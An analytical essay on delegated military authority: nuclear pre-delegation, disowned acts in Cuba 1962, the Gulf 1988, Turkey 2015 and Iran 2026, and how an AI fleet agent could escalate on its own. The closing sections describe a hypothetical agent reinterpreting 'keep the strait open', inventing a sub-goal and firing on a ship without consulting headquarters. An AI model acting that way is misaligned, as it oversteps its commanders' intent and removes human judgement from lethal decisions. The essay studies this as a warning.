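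According to the 1977 newspaper report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg recalled a more junior officer, a major at Kunsan in South Korea, who had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them into action. No published version of the rules gave authority to anyone near that rank. If the recollection is accurate, the major had either received authority that no one was entitled to give him or misunderstood the authority he had. The president would have had little chance of finding out in either case.

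### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

In January 1961 Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that, under existing arrangements, a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. By January 1963 Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, had decided that pre-delegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that McNamara recommended in March 1964 that Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson approved them that month on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

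In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changing the pre-delegation instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. The existing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack on the United States killed the president or left him missing. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries had carried it out. Johnson approved limited responses against the country responsible, and conventional responses to conventional attacks. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the earlier policy, "This was dangerous", according to a record published in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012).

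The 1959 instructions had already referred to retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible". One likely reason for the contradiction is the 1960 war plan, which offered a single massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. Planners later let a president exempt individual countries, but Burr thinks the 1964 instructions did not explicitly exempt China. If so, a commander could have followed the instructions exactly and still had no prepared order that spared a country uninvolved in the attack.

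Air defence had a similar problem. During the Cuban crisis, top defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, but they had not realised how heavily the plans and deployments relied on nuclear ones.

Less is known about later arrangements. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of the authority, but the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found signs that pre-delegation continued into the late 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any of that authority remains.

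### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and to never go off by accident or without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the *always/never dilemma*, because many measures that help with one aim hinder the other. For instance, a coded lock stops a disobedient colonel from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if everyone who knows the code is dead.

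In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver contrasts two ways of handling the dilemma. Under *assertive control*, civilian leaders use custody, codes and close supervision to keep officers from using the weapons on their own. Under *delegative control*, officers have everything they need to use the weapons, and leaders rely on the officers' training and discipline. Assertive control risks leaving the force unable to respond, while delegative control risks a launch that no leader wanted. The United States mixed the two. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons assigned to NATO but left Eisenhower's instructions in place.

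Pre-delegation belongs on the delegative side. A commander who might have to act after the capital is destroyed needs everything required to issue a valid order. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) points out that he can therefore also make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below him. The system then depends on his integrity and on how he reads his instructions. In 1957, his last year running Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The later instructions required an actual attack, so this would have exceeded his authority under them.

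Short warning times put pressure on governments to delegate authority to lower ranks. Suppose a base has 15 minutes before bombs arrive, and needs 10 minutes to get a decision from the president and 8 to launch its interceptors. Asking first takes 18 minutes, so the interceptors would launch three minutes too late. The government can speed up communication, accept the loss of the base or pre-delegate the decision to someone closer. Feaver and Geers think that communications that would survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, whereas pre-delegation costs almost nothing. This makes pre-delegation tempting even when better solutions exist.

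Time pressure is also much greater for some weapons than for others. An interceptor is useless after the bomber has dropped its bombs, but a missile on a hidden submarine can wait while the survivors work out who is in charge. Feaver and Geers therefore find the case for pre-delegation strongest for defensive weapons, which would probably also do less harm if used by accident. So a state that can protect its retaliatory forces has less reason to delegate the decision to use them.

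### Soviet practice in Cuba and after

In 1962 the Soviet Union sent roughly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba along with its better-known medium-range missiles. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the force, might have lost contact with Moscow in an American invasion.

General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said at a 1992 conference in Havana that Nikita Khrushchev had given Pliyev oral permission to use short-range Luna rockets against an invasion if he could not reach Moscow. The historian Mark Kramer challenged this, and historians still disagree about what Khrushchev told Pliyev before the crisis. The General Staff drafted a written order giving the same permission in September 1962, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On 22 October, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear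 ones. On 27 October, Moscow explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons without its approval.

By the height of the crisis, Pliyev probably did not have the authority to use nuclear weapons on his own, whatever he had been told in July. But he had the weapons, and no coded lock prevented him from using them. The ban depended on officers obeying it under fire, and on the same day his air-defence officers shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's approval.

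The Soviet system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. In the usual account, based largely on Blair's research and the testimony of the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected signs of explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted firing orders to the missiles below.

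The main dispute is over how much the crew decides. Yarynich insisted that people made the final choice, and the journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other accounts describe the system as automatic. Russian officers have said that Perimeter still exists, but its current design is secret. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter resembled American pre-delegation, with machines testing the conditions and a few junior officers receiving the authority. That is still a large transfer of judgement, because the crew would have known little beyond the sensor readings.

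### Can a secret permission deter?

If a rival thinks that killing the president will paralyse American forces, it has a reason to try. Pre-delegation removes this reason only if the rival knows or suspects that authority has been delegated. Eisenhower kept his pre-delegation secret, so he seems to have lost much of this benefit.

The government kept pre-delegation secret partly because John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allies would try to restrict nuclear use from their territory, or even expel American forces, if they found out. Secrecy also avoided a domestic argument. During the 1964 election campaign, after the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater had raised the subject, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a public statement, but Johnson did not correct the record. Feaver and Geers add that publishing too much would help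 an enemy find a way around the system.

The air-defence authority became public almost at once. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told *U.S. News & World Report* that the president had already approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft. The interview attracted little notice until the *New York Times* picked it up a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its ban on discussing the matter. Soviet planners could have read both articles, so they had reason to expect nuclear weapons to be used against their bombers even if American commanders could not reach Washington, but less reason to expect a nuclear strike on Soviet territory in that situation.

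A secret arrangement can still be useful after deterrence fails, because it keeps the force able to respond. It may also calm the side that has it. Yarynich argued that Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait out an ambiguous warning, since they no longer had to launch at once to be sure of retaliating. But neither benefit helps a rival tell whether a leader ordered a strike. If one of Felt's subordinates had used a nuclear weapon during an outage, Moscow would have had good reason to think that Eisenhower had ordered it.

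Announcing pre-delegation may make a rival more careful, because the rival learns that cutting communications in a crisis is dangerous. The drawback is that the rival also learns that a local officer might fire by mistake. Some strategists see value in this kind of risk, following Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

### What an open-ended AI mission leaves out

Nuclear pre-delegation allowed a few trusted people to use a specified class of weapon in response to a specified trigger. The hypothetical fleet in the strait has much looser permission, because it decides for itself whether its trigger, hostile intent, has been met, and it keeps that permission even when it can reach headquarters. If A had followed Eisenhower's pattern for forces abroad, the fleet could not have fired on the survey ship, because B had not mounted a major attack, but the fleet would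 also have been somewhat less useful to A.

Feaver and Geers compare nuclear pre-delegation with cyber defence, which is closer to the AI case. They expect cyber commanders to need broader and more flexible permissions, because nobody can list the attacks in advance. In most nuclear scenarios the commander would probably have had time to think, but some cyber attacks do their damage before even a local commander can assess them, so the permission may have to go to software. No person would then make the decision at the moment of attack, whereas nuclear pre-delegation still left it to a person. Feaver and Geers are fairly comfortable with automated defence that blocks malicious code on one's own network, but much more cautious about counter-attacks, partly because the attacker's identity is often uncertain. Firing on another state's ship is closer to a counter-attack than to blocking code.

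They also suggest that leaders who set out the results they want well before a crisis may get what they want "and not merely what they ask for". This is a reasonable argument for giving a machine an intent as well as a list of permissions, but it assumes that the recipient can tell the intent from the permissions. Eisenhower thought his most senior commanders needed a personal briefing to do so.

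The nuclear record offers limited reassurance, because no American commander ever used the authority and the emergencies it described never came. The arrangement survived peacetime and several crises, but we don't know how Felt's subordinates would have read the word "attack" after an hour of silence. An AI patrol fleet would apply its rules every day, so its mistakes would appear sooner and more often. A's navy could also run the survey-ship case through the software thousands of times before the fleet sailed, whereas no president could test his generals that way. Testing would help only if someone thought to include a survey ship, and mistakes can go uncorrected for years, as the error over China did until 1968 in a document that three presidents had approved or left in place.

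## How have rivals treated acts by human forces that no capital ordered?

Rivals have had to interpret uses of force that no capital had specifically ordered, or that a capital later disowned, though never a shot fired under Eisenhower's instructions. Four such cases can be compared by what authority the unit had, what it did, what the other side believed, and what the unit's own government did next. Three of them each centred on a single aircraft. The fourth, Iran's strikes on its neighbours in 2026, involved thousands of missiles and drones.

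### Cuba, 1962

Soviet air-defence crews in Cuba had permission to fire if the Americans attacked. According to most later Soviet accounts, only General Pliyev, the Soviet commander, could decide to fire in response to anything short of an attack.

On 27 October an unarmed, high-altitude American U-2 spy plane spent about an hour over the island. Cuban gunners had begun shooting at low-flying American aircraft on Fidel Castro's orders, and many Soviet officers expected an invasion at any moment. Two of Pliyev's deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, feared that the U-2 had photographed Soviet missile positions. They tried to reach Pliyev, failed, and ordered a missile battery to fire before the plane could leave. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Shooting down the plane was probably overreach because it was not attacking anyone, though officers who expected its photographs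 to guide bombers the next day might have disagreed.

Kennedy's advisers heard about the shootdown that afternoon, in a meeting that Kennedy was secretly recording. Kennedy called it an escalation and wondered how it fitted with the conciliatory letter that Khrushchev had sent the night before. McNamara said he didn't know how to interpret it. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Russian missile crew would not do so by accident. He was right that the crew had fired on purpose, but Moscow hadn't ordered it, and nobody in the room could have known that. Johnson could at least reason from the Soviets' reputation for discipline, whereas a rival watching A's fleet would have little idea how such software usually behaves.

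Four days earlier, the same group had agreed in principle to destroy a missile site if it brought down a U-2, but Kennedy held off. He was about to send Khrushchev an offer to settle the crisis. His brother Robert recalled in *Thirteen Days* that the President worried less about the first step than about "both sides escalating to the fourth and fifth step". Kennedy kept the option of attacking the air-defence sites if they fired again the next day, so he could wait without settling whether Moscow had ordered the shot.

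On the same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East during a flight towards the North Pole, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The incident again reminded Kennedy that his forces could do things he had not ordered. Khrushchev complained in his next letter that his side might have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but he did not treat the intrusion as an attack.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. Malinovsky, the defence minister, told Pliyev that his officers had been hasty and ordered him not to fire on reconnaissance aircraft. Khrushchev did not disavow the shootdown in his letter to Kennedy that day. He may not have known that Soviet forces were responsible, since he wrote to Castro as if the Cubans had fired the missile.

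### The Persian Gulf, 1988

Captain William Rogers of the *Vincennes* had the usual American authority to defend his ship, and he used it freely on the morning of 3 July 1988. After his helicopter reported fire from Iranian gunboats, he took the cruiser towards them at speed, opened fire with his superiors' permission and crossed into Iranian waters. *Newsweek* reported in 1992 that a superior had earlier told Rogers to turn back, and that Rogers had left the helicopter behind to watch the boats.

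During this fight, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. The ship's crew picked up a military transponder signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14. Officers told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, while the ship's computers recorded a steady climb. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive. Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire, and they agreed but wanted him to warn the aircraft again. He fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

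David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, had been tracking the same aircraft and had judged it no threat. He later described the shootdown as the climax of weeks of aggressiveness by Rogers. The misidentification counts as a malfunction. But Rogers had read his rules aggressively and chosen to chase the gunboats, which put his crew in a gunfight with minutes to identify an aircraft.

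Iranian leaders called the shootdown deliberate. They found it hard to believe that one of the world's most advanced radar ships could mistake a scheduled airliner for a diving fighter when the airliner was climbing along its usual route and transmitting a civilian code. Recent events also suggested intent. In April the US Navy had sunk or crippled several Iranian vessels after a mine damaged an American frigate, and Washington was increasingly helping Iraq in its war with Iran. Some Iranian leaders concluded that the United States was about to join that war openly. Many historians think this belief helped persuade Ayatollah Khomeini to accept a ceasefire two weeks later, although Iran was also losing on land and running out of money. If so, Iran accepted the ceasefire partly in response to a threat that nobody in Washington had meant to make.

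President Reagan expressed regret but called the shootdown a proper defensive action. The Pentagon first claimed that the airliner was descending and was outside its air corridor. Both claims were false, and the Navy did not correct them publicly until August. Its inquiry recommended no punishment for Rogers, and in 1990 he received a medal for his time in command of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Little of this would have persuaded an Iranian official who doubted the American account in July 1988.

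### The Turkish border, 2015

After Syria shot down a Turkish jet in 2012, Turkey publicly warned that it would treat any military aircraft approaching from Syria in a dangerous way as a threat and shoot at it. It repeated the warning in October 2015, when Russian aircraft flying missions in Syria entered Turkish airspace.

On 24 November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the border. Turkey told the UN Security Council that it had warned two aircraft ten times in five minutes and that they had then spent 17 seconds in its airspace. Russia denied that the bomber had crossed the border. Rebels in Syria killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died during the navigator's rescue.

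Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu said he had given the order himself. He probably meant that he had approved the rules, since 17 seconds was hardly enough time to consult him about one aircraft. But by claiming the act, he made it a wanted delegated act. President Erdoğan refused to apologise, but suggested that Turkey might have acted differently if it had known the aircraft was Russian.

Vladimir Putin had no reason to doubt that the Turkish government intended the shootdown, and he called it a stab in the back. Russia moved long-range air-defence missiles to its base in Syria, stopped package holidays to Turkey and banned many Turkish foods. It did not attack Turkish forces. Turkey's NATO membership made a military reply dangerous.

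Relations began to recover in June 2016, when Erdoğan sent Putin a letter of regret. By the Kremlin's account, it also said Turkey had never meant to shoot down a Russian aircraft. The next month part of the Turkish military attempted a coup, and the authorities detained the two pilots involved in the shootdown on suspicion of joining the plot. Turkey had claimed the shootdown as its own act, but eight months after it, Turkish politicians suggested that it was a rogue one, carried out to ruin relations with Russia by followers of Fethullah Gülen, the exiled cleric whom Ankara blamed for the coup attempt.

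Putin was slow to accept the new version, that the plane had been shot down without orders from the top. In December 2016, after a Turkish policeman murdered the Russian ambassador in Ankara, he said he had been sceptical of it but was starting to change his mind. He may have meant it, but he also had good reason to let the matter rest, because Russia and Turkey were by then working together on a ceasefire in Syria.

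### Oman and the "general instructions", 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran struck back at Israel and the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. The next day two Iranian drones came down on the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one hit housing for foreign workers and injured one person, and that debris from the other fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an odd country for Iran to attack, because it had been mediating between Tehran and Washington.

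Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, answered questions about this on Al Jazeera the same day. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said, in the version printed in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). He added that Tehran had told its forces to be careful about their targets, and that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated", acting on "general instructions" given in advance. Serving ministers rarely describe a delegated act so exactly within a day of the event. Iran has not published the instructions.

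Araghchi was describing *mosaic defence*, a doctrine that Iran has been developing for about two decades. Iranian planners had watched Iraq's army collapse in 2003 and wanted a force that could fight on without its leaders. Mohammad Ali Jafari, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the "Guards", who run most of Iran's missile force), reorganised the Guards into 31 commands. Each has its own intelligence, supplies, missiles and drones, and may act without live orders from Tehran, according to the think tank CAPSS India. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) compares the system with mission command. It also notes that Iran found during its war with Iraq in the 1980s that its forces fought better if they could launch without senior approval.

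The system did not work well at first. In June 2025 Israel killed many Iranian commanders at the start of a 12-day war, and Iran's salvos became smaller and less coordinated as the war went on. Before the next war, the Guards passed authority further down. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026) describes mid-ranking officers with the power to attack neighbouring states. A deputy defence minister said each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down.

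The doctrine exists mainly to defeat a land invasion. An officer whose province is under attack can see who the enemy is, and the fighting stays nearby. Long-range strikes are different because someone has to choose the targets, and a general instruction to hit American forces in the region leaves a lot of choice. Duqm is a commercial port, but the US Navy also uses it. A missile officer cut off from Tehran could easily have thought the instruction covered it, even if the foreign ministry would have told him not to strike Oman.

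On the day he disowned the Oman strike, Araghchi also presented decentralised mosaic defence as an advantage, saying it "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end" (The National, 2026). It was hard for Iran to claim full control over the war while also saying that nobody in Tehran had chosen one of its targets.

Iran soon gave different explanations. On 3 March, after Oman reported more drones, Iran's General Staff said that no Iranian military action had targeted Omani territory or ports, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). If that was true, Araghchi had no Iranian attack to disown. The next day Araghchi told Qatar's prime minister that the missiles fired at Qatar were meant for American interests. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs Receives Phone Call* (2026) records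 that the prime minister "categorically rejected" this and pointed out that the missiles had hit residential areas. Iran also denied firing the missile that Turkey intercepted on 4 March and the drones that Azerbaijan reported on 5 March.

### The apology and the halt order

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three members of an interim council that had taken over Khamenei's duties, apologised on television to the neighbouring countries. He said the council had decided the day before that the armed forces should stop attacking them. Harisi's translation in *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* has him saying that the forces had "conducted the operations that were necessary" once their commanders were gone. The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) describes them as acting "on their own authority", which goes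 further than Araghchi's earlier claim that the units were following instructions.

The halt order had an exception whose scope depends on the translation. In Harisi's version, Iran could still strike a neighbour if someone attacked Iran from that neighbour's territory. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) gives a version in which the neighbour itself had to attack. The Gulf governments were not attacking Iran, but American forces had bases in their countries, so Harisi's version left far more room for further strikes.

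The strikes continued after the council's decision. Dozens hit the Gulf states before the apology was broadcast or shortly afterwards, including three attempts on a Saudi oilfield on the Saturday morning. The strikes spread to desalination plants, airports and government buildings over the rest of that day and night.

Perhaps the order had not reached every isolated unit, or some commanders received it and ignored it. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei, and a provincial commander might reasonably have wondered whether a president, a judge and a cleric could now tell him to stop. Part of the leadership also seems to have wanted the strikes to continue. Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the head of the judiciary and another member of the council, wrote the same day that the enemy was using the territory of some countries in the region, and that "intense attacks on these targets will continue".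 A commander who read both statements could have kept firing and believed he was obeying the council.

Pezeshkian backed away from his remarks within a day. He said that the enemy had misinterpreted them and that Iran was "forced to retaliate", according to Reuters' *Iran's president says his remarks were 'misinterpreted by enemy'* (2026). Iran's mission to the UN had suggested, without evidence, that American electronic defences might have caused the hits on non-military sites. Araghchi blamed Donald Trump for killing Pezeshkian's "openness to de-escalation" by calling it a surrender.

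### How the Gulf states responded

Gulf governments treated the strikes as Iran's, despite its ministers' statements about isolated units. The United Arab Emirates closed its embassy in Tehran. On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution demanded an end to "all attacks by the Islamic Republic of Iran" on the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan, as AFP (2026) reported, and China and Russia objected that it did not mention the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

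Qatar gave the clearest answer to the disavowal. In mid-March, a day after five drones attacked the country, its spokesman, Majed Al Ansari, responded to statements by Araghchi by saying that investigations and joint teams were unnecessary. He wanted "a clear decision" to stop, according to *Advisor to Prime Minister* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Qatar cared less about who had chosen the targets than about whether Tehran would end the attacks.

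In the third week of the war, The National counted more than 3,800 missiles and drones fired at the Gulf and at least 20 deaths there. More than 2,000 of the weapons had been fired at the Emirates, while Oman had been targeted least. The Gulf states still stayed on the defensive, but this doesn't show that they believed Araghchi, because they had said before the war that they would stay out of it, and their airports, oil plants and water supplies were within easy reach of Iran. The Emirati foreign minister soon spoke of "terrorist attacks", in remarks quoted by New Lines Magazine. In April Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, complained that the Gulf states' joint political and military response had been the weakest in their history.

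### Were the first salvos too coordinated?

Mardo Soghom, a journalist who covered Iran for decades, argues in Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) that the first day's attacks disprove Pezeshkian's account. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates that day, and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Qatar alone detected 83 ballistic missiles, according to its foreign ministry's *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack* (2026). Soghom thinks disorganised units would have fired sporadically. He adds that Iran had lost even more commanders by 7 March, so if the leadership could call a halt then, it must also have had control on 28 February.

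Qatar's prime minister also thought the attacks were planned. He told Sky News that they began "maybe an hour" after the war did, The Peninsula reported.

But a planned attack can also be one that nobody ordered on the day. If 31 commands have the same instruction to hit American bases in the region once the United States attacks, they can all fire within the hour without further orders from Tehran. Araghchi had warned in February that Iran would hit those bases if the United States attacked, according to L'Orient Today. The scale of the first salvos is therefore good evidence against the claim that the forces acted on their own initiative, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they followed general instructions. If they did follow general instructions, the Iranian state would still be responsible for the campaign and could disown, at most, the choice of particular targets such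 as Duqm.

Soghom's point about the lost commanders is less persuasive, because attacks continued after the order to halt, which is at least consistent with poor control.

Other evidence also suggests poor control after the first day, but none of it is decisive. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, inferred from Israeli alerts that Iran launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on 28 February, but only four in the 24 hours to the following evening. It thought Iranian units might be struggling to coordinate, but also that air strikes had destroyed many launchers, which would produce the same drop. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, instead concluded from the barrages that followed that command and control was still functioning,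 at least for the time being.

The excuse became weaker as the war went on. The Nightly's *The Revolutionary Guards are taking over Iran* reports that a revived defence council in Tehran was later "selecting targets and directing strikes". On 12 July, hours after Araghchi had held talks in Oman, the Guards attacked Duqm again, and this time they claimed the strike. Kurdistan24's *Iran Strikes Oman Hours After Strait of Hormuz Talks* quotes them as saying that they had destroyed supply centres for naval vessels and refuelling facilities for American aircraft carriers. This suggests that the Guards considered the port a proper target, even if the foreign minister didn't, but it doesn't prove that anyone ordered the March strike. That strike may have been an aggressive reading by Araghchi's standards and still have been what the Guards' leaders wanted.

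### What made a disavowal believable

Four chosen cases can't show how often states believe each other about unordered acts. These cases are famous because they caused a crisis or came close, and a disavowal that worked quietly would have left much less of a record. The acts also differ. Rogers misidentified his target, Turkey first said its act was intentional, and only in Cuba is there good evidence that officers chose to do something their capital did not want.

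A rival's restraint also does not show what it believed. Kennedy held back while assuming that Moscow was responsible, and Russia held back even though Turkey had openly claimed responsibility. Both had strong reasons to avoid a wider war. The cases are better evidence of how a government can make its account more or less credible.

Whether the attacks stopped seems to have mattered most. Soviet crews shot down no more American aircraft after 27 October, and the settlement came the next day, so Kennedy never had to decide what the shot had meant. Iran's leaders announced a halt while missiles were still in the air. Even if the halt order was sincere, Gulf governments could not tell whether the council was unable or unwilling to stop its forces.

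A government's first account also limits what it can say later. Davutoğlu's boast made it hard to blame the pilots, and Iran's General Staff contradicted its foreign minister within two days. The false American statements of July 1988 did similar damage, although their central claim, that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, was probably true.

Punishment is harder to assess. The Turkish arrests came eight months after the act, on suspicion of plotting a coup, so they are weak evidence of sincerity. Rogers's medal clearly hurt the American account, because a government doesn't usually decorate a man who has made what it regards as a terrible mistake. Iranians still bring the medal up.

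If A disowned its fleet's attack on the survey ship, it would have no captain to punish, and scrapping one vessel would impress nobody if the others kept running the same software. A could order the whole fleet to stop firing, and B could watch for further attacks. But a vessel that had lost its link would keep following its old instructions, as Iran's isolated units supposedly did, and one more shot could make the disavowal look like a lie.

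## How does an AI system turn a broad goal into an act nobody ordered?

It takes hundreds of small decisions about where to sail, what to watch and which sensor to trust to get from the goal "keep the strait open" to a disabled ship. Officers make these decisions on a frigate, but in A's fleet an AI agent makes them by repeating the same short loop many times.

### The loop

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes this loop in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*. A large language model sits in the orchestration layer, the part of the software that directs the rest. The model reads a goal in plain language and a description of the situation. It splits the goal into sub-goals and assigns each one to a tool, which may be a database, a sensor, another AI model or a vehicle. Then it compares the results with the goal. If the goal is still unmet,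 it starts again, with a memory of what it has already tried.

Before language models, programmers had to specify in advance what should trigger an alert, such as a vessel crossing a line on a chart. An agent can take on a new goal during an operation, and programmers don't have to foresee the goal or the clues that matter to it. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the system to work out which. The agent might notice that three cameras caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and answer with a probability and its reasons.

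The agent also writes some of its own instructions. The model may sum up the situation in a sentence, such as "now tracking trucks off the road network," and pass it to smaller programs that clean up the sensor data. With that context, a program can treat a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph as one truck rather than two. If the sentence is wrong, every program that relies on it starts from the same mistake.

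### Six hours in the strait

Suppose A's fleet runs on an agent of this kind. On the first pass, it has to interpret *open*. The admirals may have meant that any ship can pass, in which case B's survey ship is simply using the strait, or that A's convoys must pass undisturbed. The four words support both readings. Without any person making the choice, the agent adopts the second, perhaps because the standing rules it reads alongside them are all about threats.

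The agent derives three sub-goals from this reading: identify every vessel near the convoy, keep each one at a distance, and clear the route ahead. No admiral wrote the sub-goal about distance, but the agent now measures its progress against it. It sends one vessel to sail beside the survey ship and tells another to radio a request that the ship move away.

The survey ship doesn't answer. The sub-goal is still unmet, so the loop repeats, and each pass adds a line to the memory. After four hours the memory might include "vessel has ignored nine warnings". That is roughly accurate, but "ignored" implies a choice, and the crew may never have heard the calls. Later passes treat the line as a fact. In the sixth hour the agent compares its record with the rules and classes the ship's behaviour as hostile intent. The rules require a threat of imminent force, so the agent has also treated persistence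 as a sign of imminence, without assessing this as a separate step.

The agent still doesn't have to fire. It can keep following the ship, block it, slow the convoy, ask headquarters or disable the ship's engine. Suppose the rules allow only necessary force. Whether force is necessary depends on the aim, and the agent's working aim is now to keep the ship away from the convoy. By that measure, the milder options have failed for six hours. A rule telling the agent to ask headquarters when in doubt might not help, because the agent would also judge whether it was in doubt.

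People decided many things beforehand, including the patrol area, the weapons and the wording of the rules, but not what any of the three words meant for this ship. The reasoning probably went wrong at the sub-goal about distance, which would be one of the least alarming lines in the log.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some AI agents in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, now or in the foreseeable future. She is mainly concerned with agents that combine data or manage a battle. Her argument starts from four features that make such agents attractive.

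An agent with *initiative* can send another sensor, switch to a different analysis or accept a lower level of confidence without consulting a person. If it remembers that tree shade made a certain vehicle look a different colour last time, it may proceed on weaker evidence. Engineers can write explicit rules about when to consult a human, but the language model interprets those rules too.

*Interpretation* lets an agent compare a drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel, and treat a mismatch as a clue. People will find it hard to retrace how the agent reached its conclusion, especially because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

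The third feature is *goal-directedness*. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would create sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. In doing so, it reworks the intentions of both its commander and its developers. Finally, *memory* affects how the agent judges each new event. It may raise its threat rating for an area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. The agent may therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, which adds to the problem of hidden action.

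Together these features move two kinds of authority from people to software. *Normative authority* is the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices. *Epistemic authority*, as Davidovic uses the term, is the right and duty to form the beliefs those choices are based on.

Davidovic then asks what the demand for human judgement requires at a minimum. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva have settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but disagree about its meaning. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). For Davidovic, under any version, human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for why a strike hit one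 target and not another. But the way data is selected and combined largely determines which target the force hits. If an agent does that work, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation, and an officer's final approval becomes what she calls "window dressing".

### Is intent enough?

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the system. Davidovic accepts that humans need not decide at every step, but replies that judgement can be too far from the outcome to serve its purposes, such as safety, responsibility and human dignity. If the agent keeps changing its sub-goals and memory, neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can adequately explain what it did.

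Adam Hepworth and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think the demand for human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They argue that the human role should move from control to command as machines become more capable. In the Australian doctrine they use, a commander leads, makes decisions, and holds responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. On this view, A's admirals don't have to decide what "hostile" means for each ship, provided they set the intent and limits well and answer for the result.

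Davidovic's argument can't rest only on the distance between intent and outcome, since no admiral would have assessed the survey ship on a crewed frigate's behalf either. It seems strongest as an objection to letting software rather than a person fill that gap, but it then depends on why human judgement matters. Someone who cares only about safety might accept a machine that made fewer mistakes than captains do, but someone who cares about dignity would not.

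The case for command relies on the unwritten knowledge that human subordinates bring to their orders. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. That is weak support for the view that intent and limits are enough to control a machine.

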